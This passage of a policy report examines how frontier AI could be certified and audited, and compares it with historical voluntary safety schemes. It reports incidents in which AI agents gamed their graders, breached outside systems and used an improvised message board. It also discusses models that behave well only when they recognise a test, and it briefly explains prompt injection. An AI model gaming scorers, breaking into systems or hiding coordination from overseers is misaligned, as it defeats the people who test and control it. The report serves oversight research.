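| UN scientific panel | Nothing directly; it summarises research on risks, opportunities and impacts | No power to test models or demand data | Annual report, the first due in July 2026 |
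| Network of safety institutes | Agents, cyber skills and safeguards in several languages, in joint tests | Open models, plus what developers grant to each member | Results of joint exercises in 2024 and 2025, largely about test methods |
| Global AI Observatory (proposal) | Incidents, a register of important systems, and facts about the industry | Would depend on what companies and governments report | Proposal only |
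| Global AGI Observatory (proposal) | Progress towards AGI, with early warnings to governments | Undecided | Proposal only |

The bodies that represent the most countries have the least access to AI companies. Developers choose to let METR and AISI in, and the UN panel has no comparable arrangement. The panel can still be useful, since governments that distrust American companies or British testers may accept a summary from scientists appointed by the General Assembly. But a summary of published research is unlikely to give early warning. The OECD's ratings were about six months old when they appeared, and at the recent rate METR's time horizon more than doubles in that time.

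An observatory meant to warn governments would need to know about models before their release. METR's public tracker covers released models, but OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack included a model meant only for internal research. The Global AI Observatory's incident reports and register would be easier to start with, because companies could supply them without handing over models. They would also provide information that benchmarks don't.

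### Skill or failure?

A time horizon indicates how much harm is possible, but not how a system will go wrong. Two models with the same horizon may behave differently when a task turns out to be impossible. METR chose to test GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities rather than its alignment because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models.

The records of the trials can reveal more than the score. METR's report on Sol, dated 26 June, described how the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the tests that would grade it. About two weeks later, Sol was one of the models behind the Hugging Face breach, where METR found the same tendency to try to fool the scorer. METR had therefore documented the central failure before the breach, although its report did not predict that hundreds of agents would work together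 or attack another company.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the misbehaviour, which suggested that the company would catch worse tendencies too. That argument became weaker over the next few weeks, because OpenAI let the run continue despite an alert and was slow to trace the breach to its own agents.

OpenAI's framework set thresholds for what a model could do, so an unusually high rate of cheating did not trigger any of them. A developer could also write an if-then commitment about behaviour. For example, if a model cheated in more than a stated share of its trials, the developer would not run it with weakened safeguards until outsiders had checked that it couldn't reach the internet.

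## What could a certificate for frontier AI show, and how would it be issued?

Letting outsiders check that an agent can't reach the internet is worth little unless people know what the outsiders examined. They might have read the company's network policy, tested one machine, or watched every evaluation for a year. Any of these could lead to a certificate, and a customer who sees only the logo can't tell which one did.

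### Four things to certify

The best-known AI certificate covers a company's system for managing AI. The standard behind it, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from December 2023 and requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. CEPA lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders. Private certifiers carry out the audits, not ISO, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for these certifiers since July 2025.

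A management-system certificate covers a company's procedures and is not direct evidence of how any model behaves. According to BSI (2026), the British standards body, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to verify the design of each system, while ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the process, with controls that a company can select. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company has a testing procedure without testing any models herself. OpenAI and Anthropic are both on CEPA's list, and their models caused all four of the incidents of 2026. Even when a company has a sound procedure for handling alerts, its on-call staff can decide that a run need not stop, as OpenAI's did on 27 June.

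*Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a Schwartz Reisman Institute report by a working group at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, found that early drafts of management system standards described how organisations should make decisions but not whether the aim was safety, efficiency or profit.

A certificate for a model would rely on tests of that model under stated conditions. For example, testers might ask it 5,000 times for help with a dangerous pathogen. The certificate would not cover the same model with new tools, instructions or safeguards. OpenAI's preliminary experiments on attacks against infrastructure suggest that such changes can matter a great deal.

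A product certificate covers the model with its instructions, data, tools and safeguards, which is closer to what customers use. The assessor tests the finished application and may read its configuration and logs. But she learns little about other products built on the same model, or about how the developer uses the model internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal evaluation, so a certificate for ChatGPT would not have covered them.

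The broadest option is to certify a developer's safety practice as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes that auditors examine a company's models, including those it uses only internally, together with its computing hardware and governance. The evidence would include computing records, incident reports, decision logs and staff interviews. Such a certificate would still not show that a particular hospital or bank had set up its own product safely.

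### From application to renewal

AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, is one example of this process. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. A software supplier might, for example, want the certificate for an agent that answers a retailer's customers and pays refunds.

The supplier and an auditor first agree on the scope. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one and which to submit. A supplier with one agent for questions and another for refunds could submit only the first.

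The standard has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to a listing by Cabahu, a company that helps applicants prepare. As evidence, the auditor needs access to the supplier's policies and technical documents and, according to the audit firm Sensiba, to its production code, configuration and logs. Sigman (2026), a manager at the audit firm Schellman, writes in the explainer *What is AIUC-1* that AIUC's own staff look for gaps and then help the applicant close them.

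AIUC then tests the agent with thousands of hostile prompts designed to make it leak data, invent facts or misuse its tools. One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in text that the agent will read. A customer's complaint might contain a line telling the agent to refund ten times the price.

The auditor decides whether the evidence meets the standard, and AIUC issues the certificate. Sigman says the whole process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC also writes the standard and accredits the auditors, which creates obvious potential for conflicts of interest.

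Somebody must then decide what to publish. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. A frontier developer would have more secrets to protect, so Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted report. The company's board, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full version. The company could correct factual errors before publication, but auditors would have to keep it from influencing their conclusions.

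After that, AIUC retests the agent at least every three months, and the auditor reviews the supplier's controls once a year. Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask for the latest quarterly results.

If the supplier replaced the model behind its refund agent a week after a retest, almost three months could pass before the next one. Brundage and colleagues propose a stricter arrangement for frontier AI, in which each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If a condition changed materially, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change. To renew the certificate, the company would have to show that its evidence was still current.

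### How sure is the auditor?

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident the auditor is in her conclusion, and she could be very confident that the company's safeguards are very poor. A certificate would therefore need both a pass mark and an assurance level.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could detect | What she could miss | Rough cost |
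|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous skills that standard tests bring out | Skills that are hard to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; sample logs; incident and computing records; staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results, staff ignoring policy | Problems outside her sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
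| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

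In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought the top two levels might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

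METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol resembled AAL-1, since METR tested one model with some extra access. An auditor at that level relies largely on the company's own account of everything outside the model, so she would probably not have learned of the improvised message board that a team at OpenAI noticed in May. An AAL-2 auditor reads incident records and could have found the message board if her sample included the evaluation systems. An AAL-3 auditor might have seen the June alert in time to stop the run.

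Certificates already on sale cover much less than this. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three services that BSI announced on 14 October 2026.

| Scheme | What it covers | Main evidence | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI biometric assessment | High-risk biometric systems, such as emotion recognition | Technical documents, quality management, and models and data where relevant | For now, preparation for the EU's legal assessment |
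| BSI performance assessment | A finished application built on a language model | Tests of correctness, consistency, relevance and toxicity | A report on results, strengths and weaknesses |
| BSI risk management assessment | A particular AI product, model or component | How the company identifies and controls the risks | A certificate, a technical report and a BSI mark |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent in use | Documents, code, logs and hostile tests | A certificate, with retests every quarter |

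BSI's biometric service remains a pilot because no EU state has yet designated BSI to issue the legal certificate. None of the four schemes examines a frontier developer's training runs, security and internal use of models together, as an AAL-2 audit would.

AIUC-1 combines an auditor's access to production code with tests of the agent, so its written requirements go further than AAL-1's in some respects. But it is weakest on catastrophic harm. Under the relevant controls, companies "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, and Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some controls of this type. An AIUC-1 certificate is therefore better evidence that an agent resists data theft than that it can't help someone cause a catastrophe.

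Germany's TÜV inspection companies plan to name their certificates according to how much they examined, so a buyer could tell from the name whether they had tested the product. ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* reports that from 2027 the companies will offer a basic check for lower-risk systems, a risk assessment that includes a site visit, and a third certificate for which they also test selected properties of the system.

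### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a certifier wants to state that an agent takes a forbidden action in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. She gives it n tasks and it never fails. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

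Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, the certifier needs about 30,000 clean trials. With 3,000 clean trials, she can only claim fewer than one in 1,000, and an agent that handles a million requests a day could still fail almost 1,000 times a day.

Even an agent that fails only once in 100,000 tasks, ten times better than the claim, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. After one failure the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the certifier needs around 47,000 trials in total. At ten minutes per trial, checking 30,000 trials by hand would take one person 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of work.

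A certificate's claim may be correct but not very reassuring. Anthropic's models broke into real systems in 6 of 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one in 23,500. If those runs were independent, they would support certifying a rate below one break-in per 10,000 runs, even though the models had broken into three organisations.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, but attackers deliberately look for prompts that random trials are likely to miss. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets past an agent's safeguards. Thirty thousand random prompts will almost certainly miss it, but someone who searches cleverly may find it within a week, use it repeatedly and post it online. Attackers who use that prompt will succeed almost every time, even though the agent hasn't changed.

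A model that recognises tests causes a different error. If it recognises 90% of the trials and behaves well in all of those, only the other 3,000 of the 30,000 are informative, and the bound rises to one in 1,000. If it recognises every trial, the certifier learns nothing about how the model behaves in use.

Agents that share information, as those in the Hugging Face attack did, are not independent either, so testing 1,200 of them together would give a certifier far fewer than 1,200 separate trials.

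Tests are much better at disproving a safety claim than at supporting one, because a single serious failure can be enough to disprove it. For rare and serious failures, a certifier can often get better evidence by examining the barriers around a model. For example, an engineer can check whether a test machine has a route to the internet. A machine without one confines the model however the model behaves. Someone still has to attack the barriers to test them, because those at OpenAI and Anthropic were found to have gaps or be missing in 2026.

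### Certificates for models that keep changing

These trials cover only the version the certifier tested. When the developer changes the model, the old trials no longer give a reliable bound, and the count may have to start again. Developers adjust models and safeguards within weeks, so an annual certificate can be out of date for most of the year.

Computer Weekly reports that Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, speaking in Singapore in May 2026, called for replacing one-time certification with continuous evidence. She would keep pre-release testing and add incident reports and monitoring of systems in use. Brundage and colleagues would check faster-changing things more often. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, and again after each new release or serious incident, while software would monitor the model's behaviour continuously.

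ETSI, a European standards body, published a specification for continuous assessment in January 2026. Software repeatedly gathers evidence about an AI system, and outside auditors can read that evidence through a secure connection. Certifiers could then judge a system on current data instead of waiting for a fixed review date, according to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing*. But the specification also lets providers assess themselves, and having more current evidence doesn't make those assessments more independent.

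Monitoring doesn't replace the initial audit, as the title of BABL AI's *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time* suggests. Software can detect that an agent is refusing fewer dangerous requests than last month, but someone must first have established that last month's level was acceptable. Certifiers also have to decide how large a change should trigger a new review, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold. Auditors would never finish if every adjustment triggered a review, but if only a new model name did, developers could make large changes without one.

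Continuous evidence and frequent one-time audits are both expensive. If a developer made a significant update every four weeks and paid for an AAL-1 audit each time, the 13 audits would cost between $3.9 million and $7.8 million a year at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. They expect continuous oversight to cost roughly the same. Since each audit takes at least a few weeks, some results would arrive after the next update. Brundage and colleagues stress that their estimates are very uncertain and that prices may fall as auditors automate more of the work.

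A leading developer could easily afford several million dollars a year, but a small company selling one agent probably could not. For the leading developer, giving outsiders permanent access to its plans and internal messages may be a greater burden than the expense.

Monitoring also finds many failures only after they happen. This is acceptable when an agent occasionally refunds the wrong amount, because the supplier can correct the payment and fix the agent. Monitoring is much less useful against failures whose harm can't be undone.

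### Does certifying outcomes help?

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Digital Trust Council, argues that certifiers should examine what AI systems do for people in practice. It compares ten existing instruments, including ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. None of the ten requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves, so a company could satisfy the three named here and still sell a useless product. Companies therefore tend to aim only for the minimum required.

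Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose certificates in tiers, much like the four levels of the LEED scheme for green buildings. The lowest tier would use evidence that many companies already have, such as safety tests and incident records. Each higher tier would require stronger evidence of good outcomes. Buyers could then compare products, which they can't easily do now. CEPA calls ISO/IEC 42001 the first global trust mark for AI, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues give it the lowest possible rating as a signal to the market. They have a point, because a certificate that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all hold doesn't help a customer choose between them.

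The proposal suits products whose effects are frequent and measurable. A hospital that uses AI to sort emergency patients can count missed diagnoses, measure waiting times, and compare both with those of similar hospitals that don't use it. Even there, certifiers would need better measures of benefit. Papakonstantinou and colleagues admit that current measures are immature, but answer that developers already produce much of the evidence for certification. But most of the evidence the paper lists is about risk.

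The proposal is poorly suited to rare catastrophic harm, because there is no outcome to measure until the harm occurs. After five years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the annual risk would still be 45%, assuming the risk is the same each year. Evidence of benefit could even mislead buyers. A model that speeds up the search for new medicines might earn the highest tier while nobody knows how much it could help someone design a weapon. Papakonstantinou and colleagues would also require a minimum level of risk control at every tier. For catastrophic harm, certification would have to rely entirely on that minimum, which would depend on the same process checks and pre-release tests that they criticise.

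Certifiers could still use outcomes if they tracked smaller failures that might precede a catastrophe. They could count unauthorised actions by agents, and measure how long a developer takes to shut a system down after an alert and how many days it takes to tell victims. Such events were common enough in 2026 to measure. For example, a developer might qualify for a higher tier only if its staff regularly stopped runs within an hour of noticing unusual traffic, as AISI's staff did in July. Companies that handle small failures well are plausibly also less likely to cause a catastrophe, but nobody yet has the data to show this for AI.

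## What did earlier standards bodies achieve before or beside the law?

Other industries have run voluntary safety schemes long enough to have results. Six cases are worth comparing: boilers and electrical goods, securities, nuclear power, commercial aviation, recombinant DNA and mail-order DNA. The useful points of comparison are how well people understood the failures at the start, what made companies join, what measurably changed, and when binding law came and whether it adopted the voluntary standard.

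The sample is small and probably skewed toward successes, because schemes that collapsed early tend to leave fewer histories. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* finds self-governance efforts rare, mostly because powerful technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses are rare, and governments developed many of them.

### Boilers and electrical goods

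Thousands of boilers exploded in the United States and Europe in the 19th century, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Few of the explosions got much attention outside the towns where they happened. Engineers knew the main causes, such as weak or cracked plates, faulty safety valves and careless operators.

Congress ordered inspections of steamboat boilers in 1852. By the historian John Burke's count, deaths from steamboat explosions fell by about four-fifths within a few years. On land, insurers acted before most legislators did. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866 and inspected the boilers it insured.

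In March 1905 a boiler explosion at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and injured 117. Massachusetts adopted boiler rules in 1907 and Ohio followed in 1911. ASME started work on a code that year, partly because manufacturers faced different rules in each state, and published it in 1915. Two states had binding rules before the national standard existed, the reverse of the order in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which describes industry standards as a layer on which domestic regulation builds.

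Some of the industry fought the code. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* recounts that several railroad managers wanted different inspection requirements, and that John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. Parker objected above all to state control of boiler design, which came as states adopted the code over the following decades. ASME worked with state authorities and, after 1919, with the National Board, an association of government boiler inspectors, to build its system for certifying manufacturers.

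Boiler explosions became much rarer in the 20th century, but nobody can say how much of the decline was due to the code. In the same decades, steel and welding improved, factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, insurers kept inspecting boilers, and the code became law.

Underwriters Laboratories, now called UL, also began with insurers. In 1893, insurers worried about the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair sent a young electrical engineer, William Merrill, to examine it. The next year he opened a small laboratory with their money. Testers could easily reproduce the main failure by overloading a wire and seeing whether the insulation burned. Manufacturers submitted their products because insurers and city inspectors looked for the laboratory's approval.

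The law adopted UL's work piecemeal. Cities and states passed electrical codes that called for approved equipment, and federal rules now require many electrical products used in workplaces to be certified by a recognised laboratory. Since 1988 UL's competitors have been able to apply for that recognition too. As with boilers, there is no good estimate of how many fires the label prevented, because it spread at the same time as better materials and stricter building codes.

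### Stockbrokers under supervision

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) operated under a law from the start. After the crash of 1929 and public hearings on Wall Street fraud, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934. The SEC could not easily police the thousands of dealers who traded outside the stock exchanges, so in 1938 Congress let dealers form associations that would write and enforce rules under the SEC's supervision. The NASD registered the following year.

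Joining the NASD was legally voluntary, but the law allowed members to give each other trade discounts and charge non-members the same prices as the public, so a dealer who stayed out was at a serious disadvantage. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all dealers. The NASD became the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, and some designers of AI schemes use it as a model.

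No reliable count of fraud before 1939 exists to compare with later years, and the best evidence concerns what the NASD missed. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC censured the NASD in 1996 for failing to police its own market, and the NASD agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement.

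Two outsiders had found the pattern in price data that was also available to the NASD. But FINRA's public records have since made the industry easier to check. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used them to find that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, and 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year.

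### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a relief valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. A valve had stuck in a similar way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but no effective warning reached Three Mile Island. The industry's problem was mainly that companies didn't tell each other about known failures.

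Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that same year. The *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in May 2026, includes INPO's own account of its work. All 22 organisations licensed to build or run commercial reactors in the United States are members. INPO sets standards that go beyond the law and inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other utilities. Unlike a certifier that gives customers a mark to look for, INPO keeps its results confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly.

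Confidential reports need some other source of pressure, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) identifies several. A second accident anywhere would have damaged every utility, which made them "hostages of each other", a phrase Rees used as the title of his history of INPO. Plant owners must also join INPO to get a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and the inspection results affect their premiums.

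The influence of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) depends on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can revoke a plant's licence. Trout writes that in one case INPO got a plant owner's two top executives removed by passing damaging information to the NRC. Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC and favours insurance as a way to regulate AI, but he also reports the view that self-regulation lasts only while companies fear stricter rules, which would leave insurers with less of the credit.

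| Average per plant or reactor, except accidents | Early 1980s | Mid-1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Significant safety events a year | 1.64 | 0.53 |
| Emergency shutdowns a year | 6 | 3.5 |
| Staff radiation dose, boiling water reactors (person-rem a year) | 1,230 | 896 |
| Lost-time accidents per 200,000 working hours | 2.14 | 0.64 |
| Share of full output available | 59.9% | 60.7% |

These figures come from *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*, a 1986 article by INPO's president, Pate. They show a large improvement in safety within about five years, but almost none in output. On a similar measure, the typical plant could deliver more than 93% of its full output by the end of 2024. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in a 1998 study and credited it with fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full power, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear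 safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

Even so, INPO can't be credited with the whole improvement. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered utilities to write new emergency procedures, and it issued a long list of other requirements in 1980. Every American plant belonged to INPO, so there were no non-member plants to compare with. Trout adds that Three Mile Island already had a liability insurer at the time of the accident, so insurance alone had not been enough to prevent it.

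INPO's inspections have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had missed the damage too. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, concluded that the industry could not be trusted to regulate itself and that the NRC lacked the resources or the commitment to regulate it.

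### How a voluntary programme delayed a rule

In staff training at nuclear plants, a voluntary standard competed with a binding one. In 1982 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to issue regulations or other guidance on training. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Worker Training*, the industry opposed a rule and offered to regulate itself, and the commissioners sided with the industry by three votes to two. In March 1985 the NRC issued a policy statement that endorsed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' accreditation of training programmes.

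Utilities took the programme seriously. According to an NRC history, INPO set up a national academy in September 1985 and accredited 131 training programmes at 31 sites within five months. Pate said utilities that missed their deadlines would be named in public and "suffer considerable public embarrassment".

Public Citizen, a consumer group, nevertheless sued. In April 1990 a federal appeals court held that a policy statement with non-mandatory elements did not satisfy the 1982 law, according to ELR's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (1990). The industry appealed, and the NRC began drafting a rule after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November. The NRC issued the final rule in 1993, 11 years after Congress had asked for it, and utilities could meet it through the INPO accreditation they already had.

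Under the voluntary scheme, workers got better training years before the rule existed, and the rule then cost little because the industry had already done the work. But the scheme also gave the commissioners a reason not to act when Congress had told them to, until a lawsuit changed that. A frontier AI developer that wanted to avoid a law could likewise use a certification scheme to give regulators a reason not to act.

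The NRC still leaves some matters to the industry. After Three Mile Island, utilities wrote guidelines for managing severe accidents, and in 2015 the commissioners chose to keep them voluntary. Each utility then promised in writing to keep its guidelines up to date, and the NRC periodically checks that it does.

This arrangement is under strain in 2026. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors belongs to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Many of the nine have roots in Silicon Valley. Some say it is too early to commit, and one, Oklo, hopes to join. The NRC's chairman has defended cuts in government inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026) warns that the NRC's own independence is under challenge. Using the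 voluntary system's success to justify weakening the NRC is risky if that success depends on fear of the NRC.

### Commercial aviation

People understood aviation's main failures unusually well by the 1990s, but only after many deadly accidents. Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, by an air-safety researcher, counts more than 89,000 aeroplane accidents since the first death in 1908. Investigators reconstructed crashes and later learned to look for the smaller events that precede them.

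The crashes of ValuJet Flight 592 and TWA Flight 800 killed 340 people in 1996. In January 1997, Boeing, the pilots' union and the airlines' trade association founded a joint safety team, according to Bozin, who was the trade association's senior director for safety. The next month, a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. Industry and government then formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to pursue that target. Its members study accidents and incident data, choose the measures likely to save the most lives, and agree to adopt them.

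The fatal accident rate fell by about 65% by 2007, short of the target. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) often cites a different measure, fatality risk, which also accounts for the share of people on board who died. Fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Anyone who sets a target for AI incidents should decide in advance how to measure progress towards it.

CAST deserves only part of the credit. AviationPros' *FAA and Industry Move Forward on US Air Carrier Training* quotes the FAA crediting CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". CAST's measures also overlapped with the law. One of the first was an alarm for planes flying towards high ground, which the FAA made compulsory under a 2000 rule. After a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people, Congress responded with stricter requirements for pilots.

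In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) consider industry groups key to the safety gains in aviation and nuclear power, and argue that such groups could do an important job for frontier AI. The record supports them, but in both industries the voluntary group worked beside a regulator with licensing powers, so neither case shows what such a group would achieve alone.

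Good data also don't guarantee that anyone will act. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found more than 15,000 records from roughly the previous three years of helicopters and airliners coming close to each other there. The FAA's *Air Carrier Roundtable Readout* describes later discussions with airlines about helicopter routes near airports, and still lists CAST among the agency's regular forums with the industry.

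### Recombinant DNA: rules for an unknown danger

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. Nobody had seen this happen or could say how likely it was. Of all the cases, this uncertainty is the closest to that about frontier AI.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to hold off on the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most work could resume with precautions matched to the suspected danger. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines that set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms, and prohibited some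 experiments.

The scientists had written the guidelines themselves, but academic laboratories followed them largely because the NIH paid for their research. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the required approvals, and the NIH took away some of his funding. Companies without NIH money could ignore the guidelines, though most said they would comply.

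Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA research and passed none. New evidence had made the danger seem smaller, and scientists lobbied hard against legislation. Some governments did make rules binding. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in 1977, and from 1978 Britain required laboratories to notify the authorities of such work.

No one is known to have fallen ill from the kind of organism the guidelines were meant to contain. We can't credit the guidelines for this, because the danger may never have existed. Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the weakened laboratory strain was very unlikely to start an epidemic, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines the following year. Better evidence of success is that researchers kept working, learned more about the risk, and loosened the restrictions within a few years. This offers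 some reassurance that early rules can be undone, though guidelines are easier to relax than statutes.

### Mail-order DNA

Companies now make DNA to order. In 2002 scientists in New York announced that they had built a working poliovirus from purchased fragments, and in 2006 a reporter for The Guardian had a short piece of smallpox DNA sent to his home. These cases made it easy to describe the risk that a supplier could ship part of a dangerous organism to someone who meant to use it.

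Five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Members check each order against a database of dangerous sequences, verify who the customer is, and keep records. The consortium estimates that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. They joined partly out of concern about an attack, partly to protect the industry's reputation, and partly to shape any official rules. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

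A dangerous customer who knows that some suppliers don't screen will go to them, so screening by 80% of the industry protects less than it would if such customers picked suppliers at random. Screening can also fail where it exists. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the order.

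No attack with mail-order DNA is known, but none was known before 2009 either. The consortium ran for 15 years without an American law requiring screening. In 2024 the White House set out to make federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. This case had the weakest government pressure, and it is the only one in which a determined wrongdoer could choose a company outside the scheme.

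### Where did the force come from?

Boilers and electrical goods are separate in this table, so the six cases take up seven rows.

| Case | Failures understood at the start | Disaster beforehand | Pressure from insurers | Pressure from government | Binding law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes, states | First state rules came before the code, and others adopted it |
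| Electrical goods | Yes | No single one | Yes | Yes, cities at first | Adopted the results piecemeal |
| Securities | Yes | Yes, the 1929 crash | No | Yes, SEC | Came first, and made membership compulsory in 1983 |
| Nuclear power | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes, NRC | Came first, and accepted INPO's training scheme in 1993 |
| Aviation | Yes | Yes | No clear role | Yes, FAA | Came first, and later required some of the same measures |
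| Recombinant DNA | No | No | No | Yes, as funder | No US statute; British rules in 1978 |
| Mail-order DNA | The route, but not how to detect every order | No | No | Weak | No US screening law in the first 15 years |

Of the seven schemes in the table, four followed disasters, three faced pressure from insurers, and six involved a government with real power. In five, people mostly or fully understood the failures, usually because many others had already died or lost money. Seven cases are too few to separate one cause from another, so they don't prove that government pressure made the schemes work. But none of the schemes had a strong record with only customers and reputation behind it, which is evidence that those aren't enough on their own.

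The table gives less support to postponing binding rules until AI's failures are understood. In securities, nuclear power and aviation, the regulator existed before the voluntary body, and knowledge accumulated while both operated. Recombinant DNA is the best precedent for acting on a danger that nobody could yet describe, and in that case the NIH could enforce precautions by withholding funding.

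### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI has some of the features that helped INPO. Only a few companies build the leading models, and a disaster at one could bring strict rules or public hostility on all of them. Trout expects an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island to hurt the whole industry in this way. Three Mile Island also warned American utilities without killing anyone at the time, and the incidents of 2026 similarly warned AI developers without mass casualties.

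The AI industry lacks other features of these earlier cases. American utilities in 1979 were mostly local monopolies, so one could teach another how to run a reactor without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and details of how a model fails may reveal how its developer trained it. Airlines also compete, but they fly many of the same aircraft, so a fault that one airline finds is useful to the others. Trout also mentions antitrust law, which can make competitors reluctant to enter into agreements with each other.

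AI developers don't have an insurer like the nuclear industry's either. Trout finds that the AI policies on sale cover only small and medium accidents with products. Insurers that don't cover catastrophes have little reason to inspect for them. The US also has no equivalent of the NRC for AI that could close down a frontier developer after a bad report from its peers.

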